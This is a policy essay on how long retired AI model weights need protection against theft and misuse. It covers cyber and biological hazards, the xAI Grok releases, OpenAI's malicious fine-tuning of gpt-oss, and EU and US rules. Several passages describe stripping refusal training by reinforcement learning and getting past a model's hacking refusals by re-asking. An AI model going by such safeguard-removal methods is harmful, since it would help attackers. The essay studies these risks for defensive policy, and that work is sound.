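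Publishing a patch can even help attackers for a while. A person or a model can often identify the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of a program, then use it against anyone who hasn't updated. An older model may be well suited to this. Lawfare, a website on national security law and policy, describes an independent evaluation in which Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, did about as well on structured cybersecurity tasks as two frontier models of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, but was worse at discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities. If replaced models have a similar profile, published patches could help them find some vulnerabilities. This is an inference from one comparison, involving a model only a couple of months behind the frontier.

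Many break-ins exploit people's mistakes rather than unknown software flaws. Someone leaves a password or access key in a public file, for example, or forgets to protect a programming interface. Software companies can't patch these mistakes, so an old model can keep finding them for as long as people make them.

### Biological defences take longer

A replaced model's biological hazard could last much longer than its cyber hazard. Companies can patch their software, but if a model helps someone produce a dangerous virus, people remain susceptible until they have immunity, usually from infection or a vaccine. Scientists may need years to develop and test a vaccine, and manufacturers then have to produce enough for everyone who needs it. Information about how to grow a pathogen also stays accurate, whereas instructions for attacking last year's software may become outdated.

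A successful biological attack could also do more harm than a typical cyberattack. A company can often restore its computers from backups after a cyberattack, although attacks on hospitals or power supplies can kill people. An epidemic can spread far beyond its first victims, and the deaths can't be reversed. Because the possible harm is so large, even a small uplift from a model could matter.

Some biological defences could work faster than vaccines. Many laboratories order artificial DNA from specialised suppliers, which can compare each order with the genetic sequences of known pathogens and toxins and check that the customer has a legitimate reason to buy it. If every supplier did this well, an attacker might have good instructions from an AI model but no way to get the DNA. Suppliers can update their screening software quickly, so defence at this step is much more like a software patch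 than a vaccine.

Screening DNA orders has the same weakness as patching software, because an attacker needs to find only one supplier that doesn't do it properly. An attacker might also disguise the sequence, split it between several orders or get the material another way. But trying to buy dangerous DNA is riskier for the attacker than scanning a computer, because the supplier can report the customer to the police and a failed order may end the plot.

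The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists DNA synthesis screening among the measures that could make society more resilient to AI-assisted biological attacks. It describes current efforts as uneven and says there is little concrete evidence of how well most such measures work against risks from AI, though some cybersecurity procedures are more mature. Industry-linked funding commitments for resilience have reached tens of millions of dollars, compared with $33.9 billion of private investment in generative AI in 2024.

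Defences against cyber misuse can arrive faster than defences against biological misuse, but the difference is easy to exaggerate. Software companies can write a patch within days, yet some computers will go without it for years. Vaccines take longer to develop, but good screening could quickly reduce a model's biological uplift. A developer would need to check how far the relevant defences have spread before deciding that an old model has become safer, because an estimate based on its age alone could be wrong in either field.

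### Attacks with models behind the frontier

Attackers are already using models that are weaker than the best ones. On 24 November 2026, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks assisted by AI. The agency said that attackers were combining hacking frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", which sell access to a model's programming interface without permission (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

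Security professionals originally designed the frameworks for authorised tests, in which they attack a client's systems to find weaknesses. The most prominent is Artex, which was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October. The FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. The NCSC named five others and expected the tools in use to change over time.

The frameworks were faster and searched more thoroughly than people working without them, and they were cheap to run on a large scale. But the agency said the frameworks exploited no new weaknesses and gave attackers no capability that a typical attacker couldn't already get. Standard security practice could have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. The frameworks also generated a lot of suspicious activity, which made them easy to detect, though future ones might be stealthier.

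This is good evidence that a model doesn't have to be at the frontier to help criminals. In terms of the formula, such a model seems mainly to allow more attempts at a lower cost, with little change in what a skilled attacker can achieve. The evidence also supports the idea that better tools can make existing weights more dangerous, since attackers got much of the benefit from the frameworks.

The evidence is weaker for replaced closed models. Open models can't account for the whole rise, because some attackers bought access from illegal resellers and may have been using current flagships. The open models involved may also have been quite new. Because those models are already public, a stolen closed model of similar strength might add little hazard.

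Three weeks earlier, officials had said that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the surge in newly discovered vulnerabilities. Both statements can be true if attackers were mostly using AI to find old, familiar mistakes, many of which an old model could find.

These reports cover computer attacks and contain no comparable public record for biology. Much of the case for protecting old weights against biological misuse rests on tests of what models can do, such as those that led Anthropic to strengthen security for Claude Opus 4. Such tests are a reasonable basis for precaution, but they can't show how many people would try to build a biological weapon or how often they would succeed.

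### The record of weight theft

This hazard leads to harm only if someone obtains the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025, but it noted other security breaches at leading AI companies, including one of Microsoft's email systems. The earlier leaks of Meta and Mistral models are consistent with that finding, because they involved copies that Meta had shared with approved researchers and Mistral with early customers, not break-ins at the developers.

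The attacks on Fireworks AI in October 2026 came closer to a theft of weights. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that the first attack began with the unauthorised use of internal login credentials. The company found that this breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited number of accounts. Secrets here are keys that let people or programs into other systems. 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, an article on the Chinese news site DoNews, says that the intruders gained access to unfinished model weights.

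Fireworks hosts and customises models for other companies and doesn't develop its own frontier models. The affected weights belonged to customers and were incomplete, so the case doesn't establish that anyone has stolen a finished frontier model. The attackers also don't seem to have been looking for weights, and may have found them by chance. DoNews describes the attack as an attempt to steal access to AI models and resell it on the black market at the victims' expense.

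The small number of publicly known thefts is weak evidence that weights are safe. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the developer may never notice. A government that steals a model to use in secret has no reason to announce it, and a company that discovers the theft may prefer to keep quiet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some developers have made no public commitment on weight security, and that improvements such as securing the hardware supply would probably take years.

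The second Fireworks attack came through an outside cloud provider that hosted some of the company's development machines. A developer may leave copies of a replaced model in similar places, including research servers and the systems of cloud companies that still sell it. Locking the main archive would not protect those copies.

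## The release of old weights by xAI, and how OpenAI's gpt-oss differs

Old weights can also become public without theft if the developer publishes them. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, has come closest to doing this routinely. TechRadar's *Elon Musk says Grok 2 is going open source* reports that Musk planned to open each model in the Grok family, which powers xAI's chatbot, once the next one was complete. xAI published the weights of one flagship in 2024 and another in 2025, but it doesn't seem to have kept its promise to publish a third. SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026 and now runs the business as SpaceXAI.

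| | Grok-1 | Grok 2 | Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | November 2023 | August 2024 | February 2025 |
| Release of weights | March 2024 | August 2025 | Promised for about February 2026 |
| Age at release | 4 months | 12 months | 12 months, if on time |
| Newest Grok on sale | Grok-1 itself | Grok 4 | Grok 4.6, by August 2026 |
| Licence | Apache 2.0, which allows almost any use | xAI's own, with restrictions | None yet |
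| Standing at release | Behind GPT-4 | Behind the leading Chinese open-weight models | Not applicable |
| Misuse tests published with the weights | None known | None known | Not applicable |

### From Grok-1 to Grok 2

xAI published Grok-1's weights on 17 March 2024, less than two weeks before it announced Grok-1.5, so Grok-1 was still the company's current model at the time. TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026) gives Grok-1 as an example of a pattern in which xAI opens a model once its successor is stable, but these dates don't quite fit that pattern. The published version was a base model that xAI had not yet trained to hold a conversation, and it had no refusal training for anyone to remove.

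Grok 2 is a much better example of a company releasing a replaced flagship. Musk announced the release on 23 August 2025, when the model was a year old and xAI had already launched Grok 3 and Grok 4. He called it Grok 2.5 and "our best model last year" in a post quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk’s xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5*. The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model* notes that the files are named Grok 2. xAI describes the model only as one it trained and used in 2024.

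xAI's *Grok 2*, the download page for the weights, puts the files at about 500 gigabytes and says that running the model requires eight graphics processors (GPUs) with more than 40 gigabytes of memory each. Beebom's *Elon Musk Open-Sources Grok 2.5; Pledges Grok 3 Release in Six Months* gives the model's size as 268 billion weights. At 8 bits per weight, the setting in xAI's instructions, they take up 268 gigabytes, which just fits in the GPUs' combined memory. Other people have since posted ten quantised versions and seven versions that they had trained further. xAI does not control who downloads these copies or how they use them.

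Grok 2 probably gave malicious users little that they couldn't already get. Beebom's report on the release ranked several Chinese open-weight models, including Qwen 3, DeepSeek V3.1 and Kimi K2, among the leading models, and an attacker could download any of those instead. But this judgement is based on general ability, and a model that trails on general tests can still be more capable than its rivals in one dangerous subject. xAI's download page doesn't mention tests for biological or cyber misuse. The safety concerns reported in Outlook Business' *Elon Musk's xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5, But License Restrictions Spark Debate* were about hateful and conspiratorial answers from earlier versions of Grok.

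### What the licence protects

Grok 2's licence is stricter than Grok-1's. Under the version dated 4 November (xAI, 2025), anyone may use the model for research and other non-commercial purposes. Businesses may use it if they follow xAI's acceptable use policy, which requires them to obey the law and not to harm people or property. Nobody may use the weights or their output to train another general-purpose AI model. A user who breaks the terms loses the licence and must delete every copy.

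These terms protect xAI's commercial interests better than they protect the public. A competitor that trained a new model on Grok 2 would be an identifiable company with assets, so xAI could sue it. A licence won't deter a criminal who wants to write malicious software, and xAI would probably never learn of the breach. The licence also makes users responsible for adding suitable filters and human oversight, which a malicious user has no reason to do.

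The ban on training other models also suggests that xAI still saw some commercial value in Grok 2 a year after launch. The AI engineer Tim Kellogg described the licence as "custom with some anti-competitive terms", according to Deccan Chronicle. xAI gave up technical control of the model when it published the weights, but it still tried to keep competitors from profiting from it.

### The promise to release Grok 3

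When Musk announced the Grok 2 release, he also promised to open-source Grok 3 in about six months (Dey, 2025, *Musk says xAI open sources Grok 2.5*, Reuters). That put the expected release in late February 2026. When asked on X on 8 February whether Grok 3 would be made openly available, Musk answered "Yes", TechBriefly reported.

The date passed without a release. Daily News' *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3*, an undated item online by July 2026, describes Reddit users complaining that the model was still closed. It is a weak source, but no report of a release seems to have followed. As of early December 2026, Grok 3 therefore appears to be more than nine months overdue.

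Outsiders can only guess at the reason for the delay. Grok 3 was still powering features on X in February 2026, so xAI may have thought the model too useful to give away. The merger with SpaceX may have changed the company's priorities, or xAI may have neglected its promise. No public information suggests that a misuse test caused the delay.

Musk has since made a similar promise about a newer model. Machine Heart's *Grok Survives xAI Shutdown with 1.5‑T V9‑Medium Model* reports a plan to open a model with half a trillion weights by the end of 2026. This model, which the company had tested publicly as Grok 4.2, was still its main one at the time of the report. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) covered the launch of Grok 4.5 in July, so if Musk keeps to the end-of-2026 date, the company will release its former flagship's weights only about half a year after replacing it. By comparison, Grok 2 was two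 generations behind when its weights came out.

These releases could also matter more in future because xAI has caught up with its competitors. In August 2026, its Grok 4.6 scored about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Max on a widely followed index of model ability, according to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026). Publishing year-old weights is a fairly small step for a company whose models trail the best open ones, but a company at the frontier could be releasing a model that needed strong protection at launch.

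### xAI's risk framework

xAI's Risk Management Framework, the company's own safety rules, is dated 20 August 2025, three days before the release of Grok 2. For biological and chemical misuse, it set a limit on how often a model may answer restricted questions: fewer than 1 in 20. It also relied on filters that check what users ask and what the model replies.

A limit like this makes sense for a model that runs on xAI's own servers, because it applies to the model as customers will use it, with refusal training and filters in place. Neither safeguard protects weights that anyone can download, so a model that answers 1 restricted question in 20 on the day of release might soon answer all of them. To judge a release of weights, a developer needs to know how well the model can answer once it no longer refuses.

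### gpt-oss was a new model built for release

On 5 August 2025, less than three weeks before xAI published Grok 2, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI had trained them in order to publish them, and neither had ever been its flagship. It kept its leading models of the time, including o3, closed. News reports often treated the two companies' releases as part of one trend despite this difference.

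This gave OpenAI choices that a developer doesn't have with an old flagship. It could decide the models' size and what they should learn, knowing that it would lose control of them. It filtered hazardous material out of the training data, especially on biosecurity, and roughly halved the data from several biology collections. It could also test the models before releasing the weights, and keep them closed if the results were bad.

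The precautions with the training data may have achieved less than hoped. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data it had not halved. After OpenAI trained both to stop refusing, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict, so halving the data had no substantial effect on the scores. This doesn't contradict research in which filtering made models harder to retrain for harm, because halving the data on a subject still leaves a model plenty to learn from. OpenAI had already used the same filters for GPT-4o, so at least one of its older flagships had some of the same protection.

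### How OpenAI tested the worst case

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as they could in biology and computer security, a method they called malicious fine-tuning. Developers had usually judged the safety of an open-weight model by how often it refused harmful requests. The researchers argued that this tests the wrong model, because a determined attacker will change the weights first.

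The team imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but couldn't train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and is adjusted to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The team first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model did about as well as before on a test of graduate-level science.

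For biology, the team also trained the model to search the web, because earlier research had found that browsing greatly improves results on biological risk tests. The training material included public and internal biology questions. The team also made exercises by having o3 insert mistakes into real laboratory protocols for gpt-oss to find.

For computer security, the team trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find hidden text. The model had a command line, standard hacking tools and web access, but the team blocked websites that published solutions.

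The team then compared the results with o3 and with three Chinese open-weight models that anyone could already download: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. It used a version of o3 that didn't refuse biology questions, to represent what an attacker might get out of a leading closed model. OpenAI had judged that o3 fell short of High, the level in its Preparedness Framework at which a model needs stronger safeguards. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

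| Biology test | What the model had to do | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions on practical know-how for making a biological threat | One point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Find mistakes in laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers about the stages of making a biological threat | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
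| TroubleshootingBench | Explain why experiments with unpublished protocols went wrong | Lower | Clearly above all three |
| Four tests by SecureBio, an outside non-profit | Show knowledge of pathogens, laboratory methods and virology | Similar on average | About 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with web browsing |

Fine-tuning greatly changed some of these scores. The released model scored zero on Gryphon Free Response because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model beat human experts, who scored roughly 20%. On ProtocolQA, the fine-tuned model stayed below the expert score of 54%, even after training on purpose-made exercises.

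The cyber training improved the model very little. The fine-tuned model did slightly better on professional-level challenges, but the gain was small enough to be chance, and it remained below o3. In five harder tests, the models had to attack a simulated network from start to finish, and every model scored zero unless it received hints. gpt-oss already complied with the cyber tasks before fine-tuning, so there were no refusals to remove, and web browsing produced useful information only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a good approach too soon.

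An attacker can also make up for a weak model by trying again and again. Wallace and colleagues estimated the effect with this formula for the percentage of challenges solved within k attempts:

100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

Here p is the chance of success on a single attempt, and the exponent α accounts for a model's tendency to repeat its mistakes. If α is 1, every attempt is independent, and a model with a 10% chance each time needs about 14 attempts to reach a 75% chance of success. If α is 0.5, it needs about 173. Using the values that best fitted gpt-oss, the team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts to reach 75% on the professional challenges. Attackers could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws on their own computers, but hundreds of failed attempts against a live system would probably attract attention.

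### What OpenAI concluded

Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities of open-weight models but didn't substantially advance them, and that the added risk of release was small. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that even the fine-tuned model didn't reach High in either field. Another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most of the biology tests.

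The comparison with open-weight models probably makes gpt-oss look more dangerous than it was. The team didn't maliciously fine-tune the Chinese models or give them the same tools, so an attacker could have made them more capable than their scores suggest. This strengthens the conclusion that gpt-oss added little danger.

The conclusion about the High threshold is less certain. The training sets were fairly small, the software around the model was simple, and better tools might have produced a more capable attacker. Most of the tests were also harmless stand-ins for the steps of a real attack. OpenAI was judging a model it wanted to release, although it brought in SecureBio for some of the tests and asked other outside groups for feedback.

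Even so, this is far more evidence than xAI published with either of its releases. OpenAI asked how dangerous the model could become and how much it would add to the capabilities people already had. Wallace and colleagues thought developers should consider both, because small added risks can accumulate over many releases.

### The same test on an old flagship

A developer could apply the same process to a replaced model before deciding whether to publish it. For many old flagships, one part of the test would probably support publishing and the other would support withholding.

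Claude Opus 4 is a good example because Anthropic already protected it as a possibly dangerous model at launch, and malicious fine-tuning would aim to make it more dangerous. Unless new tests showed that Anthropic had been too cautious, Opus 4 would fail a test based on a fixed level of danger, however old it was. But it might well pass a comparison with open-weight models, because by September 2026 it was 16 months old and Mozilla was reporting estimates that open-weight models trailed closed ones by about four months.

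Grok 2 might pass both parts, though its scores at launch would be a poor guide. Wallace and colleagues expected only modest gains from further training because OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss heavily with reinforcement learning. Older models have usually had much less of it, so an attacker with the same budget might improve them more. But few attackers would spend $1 million on Grok 2 when they could start from a better model for free.

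Size could matter too. Wallace and colleagues note that many harmful capabilities depend on combining knowledge of the world, which reasoning alone can't replace. A large old flagship might contain more obscure facts than a smaller open-weight model that outperforms it at mathematics and programming. A developer would therefore need to compare the models on each kind of misuse rather than rely on a general ranking.

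The test also doesn't cover the risk that an old flagship's weights can reveal weaknesses in its successor. The release of gpt-oss posed less of this risk. To assess it, a developer would have to test whether attacks on the old model still worked on the new one.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the weights of any replaced flagship since it released gpt-oss, not even those of o3, which it had used as an example of a model below the High level. A rating below High is evidently not enough to make OpenAI release a model's weights, perhaps because they would show competitors how the company builds its models. OpenAI also tested o3 without malicious fine-tuning, which might raise the model to High. Release is harder to justify for some later models, such as ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI launched in July 2025 and treated as High in biology.

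### Research on old models

Alomar (2025) reports in *Grok 3 will be out in six months, says Elon Musk* that supporters say open releases let outsiders study how a model works and test its safety, and help universities and small companies compete. An old flagship model has particular value to researchers because millions of people may have used it. If its developer withdraws it, nobody outside the company can repeat earlier experiments or investigate problems discovered later. Some research, such as tracing which parts of a model produce a harmful answer, needs direct access to the weights.

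A release of weights alone supports only part of this work. The European Open Source AI Index's *Grok 2* records that xAI published the finished model without its base weights, training code, or information about its training data. Researchers can examine how Grok 2 behaves, but they can't compare it with the version before safety training or find out which data gave it a particular ability.

The more serious objection is that a developer can give a few hundred researchers access to a model without giving it to everyone else. A public release gives the same files to people who want to misuse them, and the developer can't take them back if the researchers discover something dangerous. This objection matters for a model like Opus 4, but not much for one like Grok 2, which was weaker than other open models.

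### Continuity for users

People build software and habits around a particular model, and retiring it can disrupt both. Publishing the weights would let them keep using the model for as long as they liked, at no further cost to the developer. It would also protect them if the developer changed its prices or went out of business.

Few users can run a flagship model themselves. Most would need a company with suitable hardware to run it for them, and companies will do that only if there are enough customers. xAI's download page showed that none of Hugging Face's partner companies was offering Grok 2, although 92 people had asked for it. The page also listed about 7,800 downloads in the previous month, so the release helped some people, but probably not the typical person who had used Grok 2 on X.

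A developer can also keep an old model available without publishing its weights. It could charge a higher price for access, or let one cloud company run the model under contract, with the usual monitoring and account bans. Either option costs more than publishing the weights, and some customers would find the price too high. Neither would help customers who can't send their data to another company.

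### Competition with China

Chinese companies publish many of the best open-weight models, and some Americans want an alternative. In *Elon Musk’s xAI joins open-source AI race against China*, Jiang presented the release of Grok 2 as part of this competition with China. If developers around the world build on Chinese models because nothing else is free, American companies may lose influence over later tools and standards.

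Old flagships are poorly suited to this competition. Suppose a closed model leads the field at launch and open-weight models match it four months later. If its developer releases the weights a year after launch, the model will already be about eight months behind the best open models. Grok 2 was in a similar position. It was also large and expensive to run, and its licence was more restrictive than those of many competing models.

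A developer could release its flagship's weights sooner, while the model was still better than any open one. The model would then compete with the best Chinese models for users, but it would also give attackers something they couldn't already get. It can hardly do one without the other unless it is better at ordinary work but not at dangerous work. OpenAI tried to achieve this with gpt-oss by focusing training on science, mathematics and programming and limiting what the models learned about biology. A developer can't do the same with an old flagship because its training is already complete.

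Companies also have reasons to release old models. TechRadar suggests that xAI could keep its best products exclusive while using older versions to win goodwill, attract new customers and get free improvements from outside programmers. The company gets these benefits, while any harm from misuse falls mostly on other people. The company also gives up less by publishing a model as its sales decline. Musk's stated plan to release each model's weights after the next model comes out fits these incentives, but the delay over Grok 3 shows that a company may still hold on to an old model.

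### Access for approved researchers

A developer can meet much of the need for research by giving access only to approved researchers. They could apply with a proposed experiment, and the developer, or preferably an independent body, would check their identities and plans.

The way researchers get access matters as much as who they are. If they receive copies of the weights, any one of them can leak them, carelessly or deliberately, as happened with Meta's model in 2023. It is safer to keep the weights on the developer's computers, or in a secure facility run by a third party, and let researchers send their experiments there. They could retrain the model or inspect its internals, but would take away only their results. Outside teams could even repeat OpenAI's worst-case tests this way without keeping a dangerous version of the model.

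The computing doesn't have to cost much, because the model doesn't have to run all the time. Grok 2 needs eight GPUs. At an illustrative rental price of $2.50 per GPU per hour, a week of continuous use would cost about $3,400. Larger models and retraining would cost more, and the developer would also have to pay for staff, security and checks on what leaves the system.

Approved access, unlike publication, leaves the developer in control of the research. It could turn away critics, delay an embarrassing project or close the programme to save money. An independent selection panel and a fixed commitment to keep the model available would reduce this problem. Researchers in countries with few connections to large AI companies might still struggle to get access, whereas anyone with enough hardware can study Grok 2. But a developer that begins with approved access can publish the weights later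 if the model proves harmless.

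## Rules that end protection once an open model is as capable

A developer that keeps an old model closed has to decide how long to guard its weights. In 2025 the European Union and the United States each adopted a rule that made the answer depend partly on other companies' releases. Under both rules, the obligation to protect a closed model ends once the best open-weight model is good enough by comparison.

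### The EU exemption

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. Companies can sign the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) to help show that they comply. In Commitment 6, signatories promise enough security to keep the risks from theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release acceptable. The commitment lasts until the weights become publicly downloadable or the company securely deletes them, so replacing or retiring a model doesn't end it.

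The one-sentence exemption applies to a model if its capabilities "are inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" whose weights anyone can download. The exempt model's age and sales don't matter, and neither does the open model's licence.

Commitment 6 doesn't define "capabilities" or name any tests, so it could end protection once an open model is better overall, or only once it is better at everything. Under the stricter reading, a closed model that still leads in virology would keep its protection. That reading can also protect a model for too long. If one open model is better at biology and another is better at hacking, an attacker can download both, but the closed model stays protected because neither beats it at everything.

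The exemption covers only the security commitment. A company must still analyse the model's risks, decide whether they are acceptable and keep its report to the AI Office up to date. Following the code does not conclusively prove that a company complies with the AI Act, so a company that relied on the exemption could still face questions about its security.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's enforcement powers followed a year later. Companies have until August 2027 to bring older models into compliance. Claude Opus 4 is one of these older models, so its deadline comes more than a year after its retirement.

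### The American rule

The US rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, added model weights to the technologies that need an export licence. The new entry, 4E091, covered closed-weight models trained with at least 10²⁶ mathematical operations. Training a simple model takes about six operations per weight for each token of training data, so a model with 500 billion weights would reach the threshold after about 33 trillion tokens.

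The rule governed where a company could send weights and didn't set security standards for storing them in the United States. For most destinations, officials would deny licence applications by default. Companies based in the United States or 18 other countries and territories could use an exception to the licence requirement if they met certain security conditions. A model that dropped out of entry 4E091 would no longer have been subject to either the licence requirement or those conditions.

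The bureau described the exclusion as covering closed models "less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model". The legal test, in Note 2 to the entry, was more complicated:

1. Find the most advanced open-weight model, using an aggregate of widely used benchmarks.
2. Estimate how many operations it would take to train an equally capable model with the most efficient published methods. Call this number T.
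3. Compare T with C, the number of operations that the developer used to train the closed model. If C is less than T, the closed model needs no licence under this entry.

This test does not measure what the closed model can do. Suppose T is 3 × 10²⁶, and a company trains a closed model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, using secret methods that are twice as efficient as the published ones. The model is as capable as one trained with 4 × 10²⁶ operations using published methods. That makes it better than the best open model, but the rule does not control it. The bureau knew companies had such methods, because it cited them as one reason closed models were ahead.

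Note 2 also specified that T "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements". If researchers found a cheaper way to train a model, T would stay where it was, and a better open model could only push it up:

new T = the larger of the old T and the latest estimate

This gave exporters certainty, since a model that was free of control couldn't later come back under it. It also meant officials couldn't use Note 2 to restore control if they discovered that an excluded model was dangerous.

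The bureau never used the test to decide a real case. When it published the rule, it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so Note 2 probably had nothing to exclude yet. Industry and allied governments protested, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes, and in May 2025 the bureau announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule. In February 2026, it sent the White House a draft rule that would have rescinded parts of the framework, but it withdrew the draft in March, as Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports.

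The formal end came on 19 November 2026, with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). That rule rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, and Morrison Foerster confirms that it removed entry 4E091. The Commerce Department had meanwhile used a separate order, in June 2026, to require licences for foreign access to two Anthropic models, according to Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*

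### Why steal the weaker model?

The Bureau of Industry and Security gave a simple reason for excluding weaker closed models. Anyone who wanted to threaten American security with AI could download the best open model, and so would have "no incentive to divert" the weights of a less powerful one. Written out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Attackers can download the best open model.
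2. Because that model is more powerful than the closed one, it is at least as useful for whatever they want to do.
3. It costs them no more to use than the stolen model would.
4. They therefore gain nothing by stealing the closed model, and guarding it prevents no harm.

If the premises are true, the closed model's marginal hazard is zero, even if its misuse hazard is large. The bureau stated that anyone could get the best open model, but it did not state its assumptions about usefulness and cost, which are the weaker parts of the argument.

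The argument also leaves out thieves who want to search the old weights for clues about weaknesses in the developer's current flagship. A stronger open model from another company may be a poor substitute, because it has less in common with that flagship.

### Better on average, worse at hacking

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows how far general ability and dangerous ability can differ. Moonshot launched the model in July 2026 and later released its weights under its own licence, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms. In *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, Krywko (2026) reports that it generally beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on Moonshot's own benchmarks. It also came close to the best closed models on some practical work. Mozilla lists its score on a test of command-line tasks as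 88.3, against 88.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, though companies ran most of these tests on their own models.

The British and American government institutes that test AI models, AISI and CAISI, found a much larger gap in hacking. In one test from their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), each model had to write a working attack for each of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's computer. The most capable closed models achieved it on 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

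The institutes also tested whether the models could carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with about 20 computers. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven out of ten for the strongest closed models. The samples are small, and the simulated network had no defenders, but the difference in the browser test is too large to dismiss.

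The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the model's weakness at hacking. A developer that trains a model on a competitor's answers might gain much of the competitor's general ability but little of its hacking skill, especially if the competitor blocks hacking requests. If so, open models could regularly catch up on ordinary benchmarks before they do on dangerous tasks.

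Kimi K3 scores higher than GPT-5.5 on most of Moonshot's benchmarks, so a company could argue on a loose reading of Commitment 6 that GPT-5.5 no longer needs protection. But AISI singled out GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview for some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever measured. If GPT-5.5 is still better than Kimi K3 at hacking, a criminal would have a good reason to steal it.

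The same problem can arise within a single average. Suppose a closed model scores 70 in mathematics, 75 in programming and 60 in virology, and an open model scores 85, 90 and 40. The open model has the higher average, 72 to 68, but the closed model is 20 points better in virology, the subject that matters most to a bioterrorist. Note 2's aggregate of benchmarks would hide this gap, which could be found by comparing the models separately for each type of misuse.

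### Safeguards rarely get in the way

The government's argument would also fail if the open model's safeguards were much harder to remove than the closed model's. An attacker might then prefer to steal a weaker model that would comply. At present, open models' safeguards aren't much of an obstacle. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out attacks. Another Chinese open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, sometimes refused hacking tasks, but testers got past this by asking again a few times.

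The institutes switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards for the comparison. This makes them look more dangerous than they are in ordinary customers' hands, but it is the right comparison for theft because a thief wouldn't face those safeguards.

Safeguards could matter more if developers of open models removed dangerous material from their training data. An open model trained this way might outscore an old flagship on every general test and still contain less information about pathogens.

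### The cost of running Kimi K3

Anyone can download Kimi K3 for free, but running it costs money. Its 2.8 trillion weights take up 2,800 gigabytes at 8 bits each, which would fill 35 accelerators (specialised chips that run AI models) with 80 gigabytes of memory apiece. Quantising the weights to 4 bits would cut this to 18 accelerators. The model also needs memory for the text it is processing, so a practical system would be larger.

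A cheaper model can be worth stealing even if it is no more capable. Let V be what a model's help is worth to an attacker, r the cost of running it and s the cost of stealing the closed weights. Theft pays when:

V(closed) − r(closed) − s > V(open) − r(open)

If both models would do the job equally well, the two V terms cancel, and theft pays when s is less than r(open) − r(closed). Suppose the attacker needs four weeks of computing. At an illustrative $2.50 an hour for each accelerator, running the open model on 64 accelerators would cost about $108,000, while running an old closed model that fits on eight would cost about $13,000. Theft would pay if it cost less than the difference, roughly $94,000.

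Stealing the old weights probably costs far more than $94,000 while they are well protected, but it may not once the developer relaxes security. The claim that nobody would bother to steal a weaker model can therefore be true partly because the model is well guarded, and can become less true when the developer stops guarding it.

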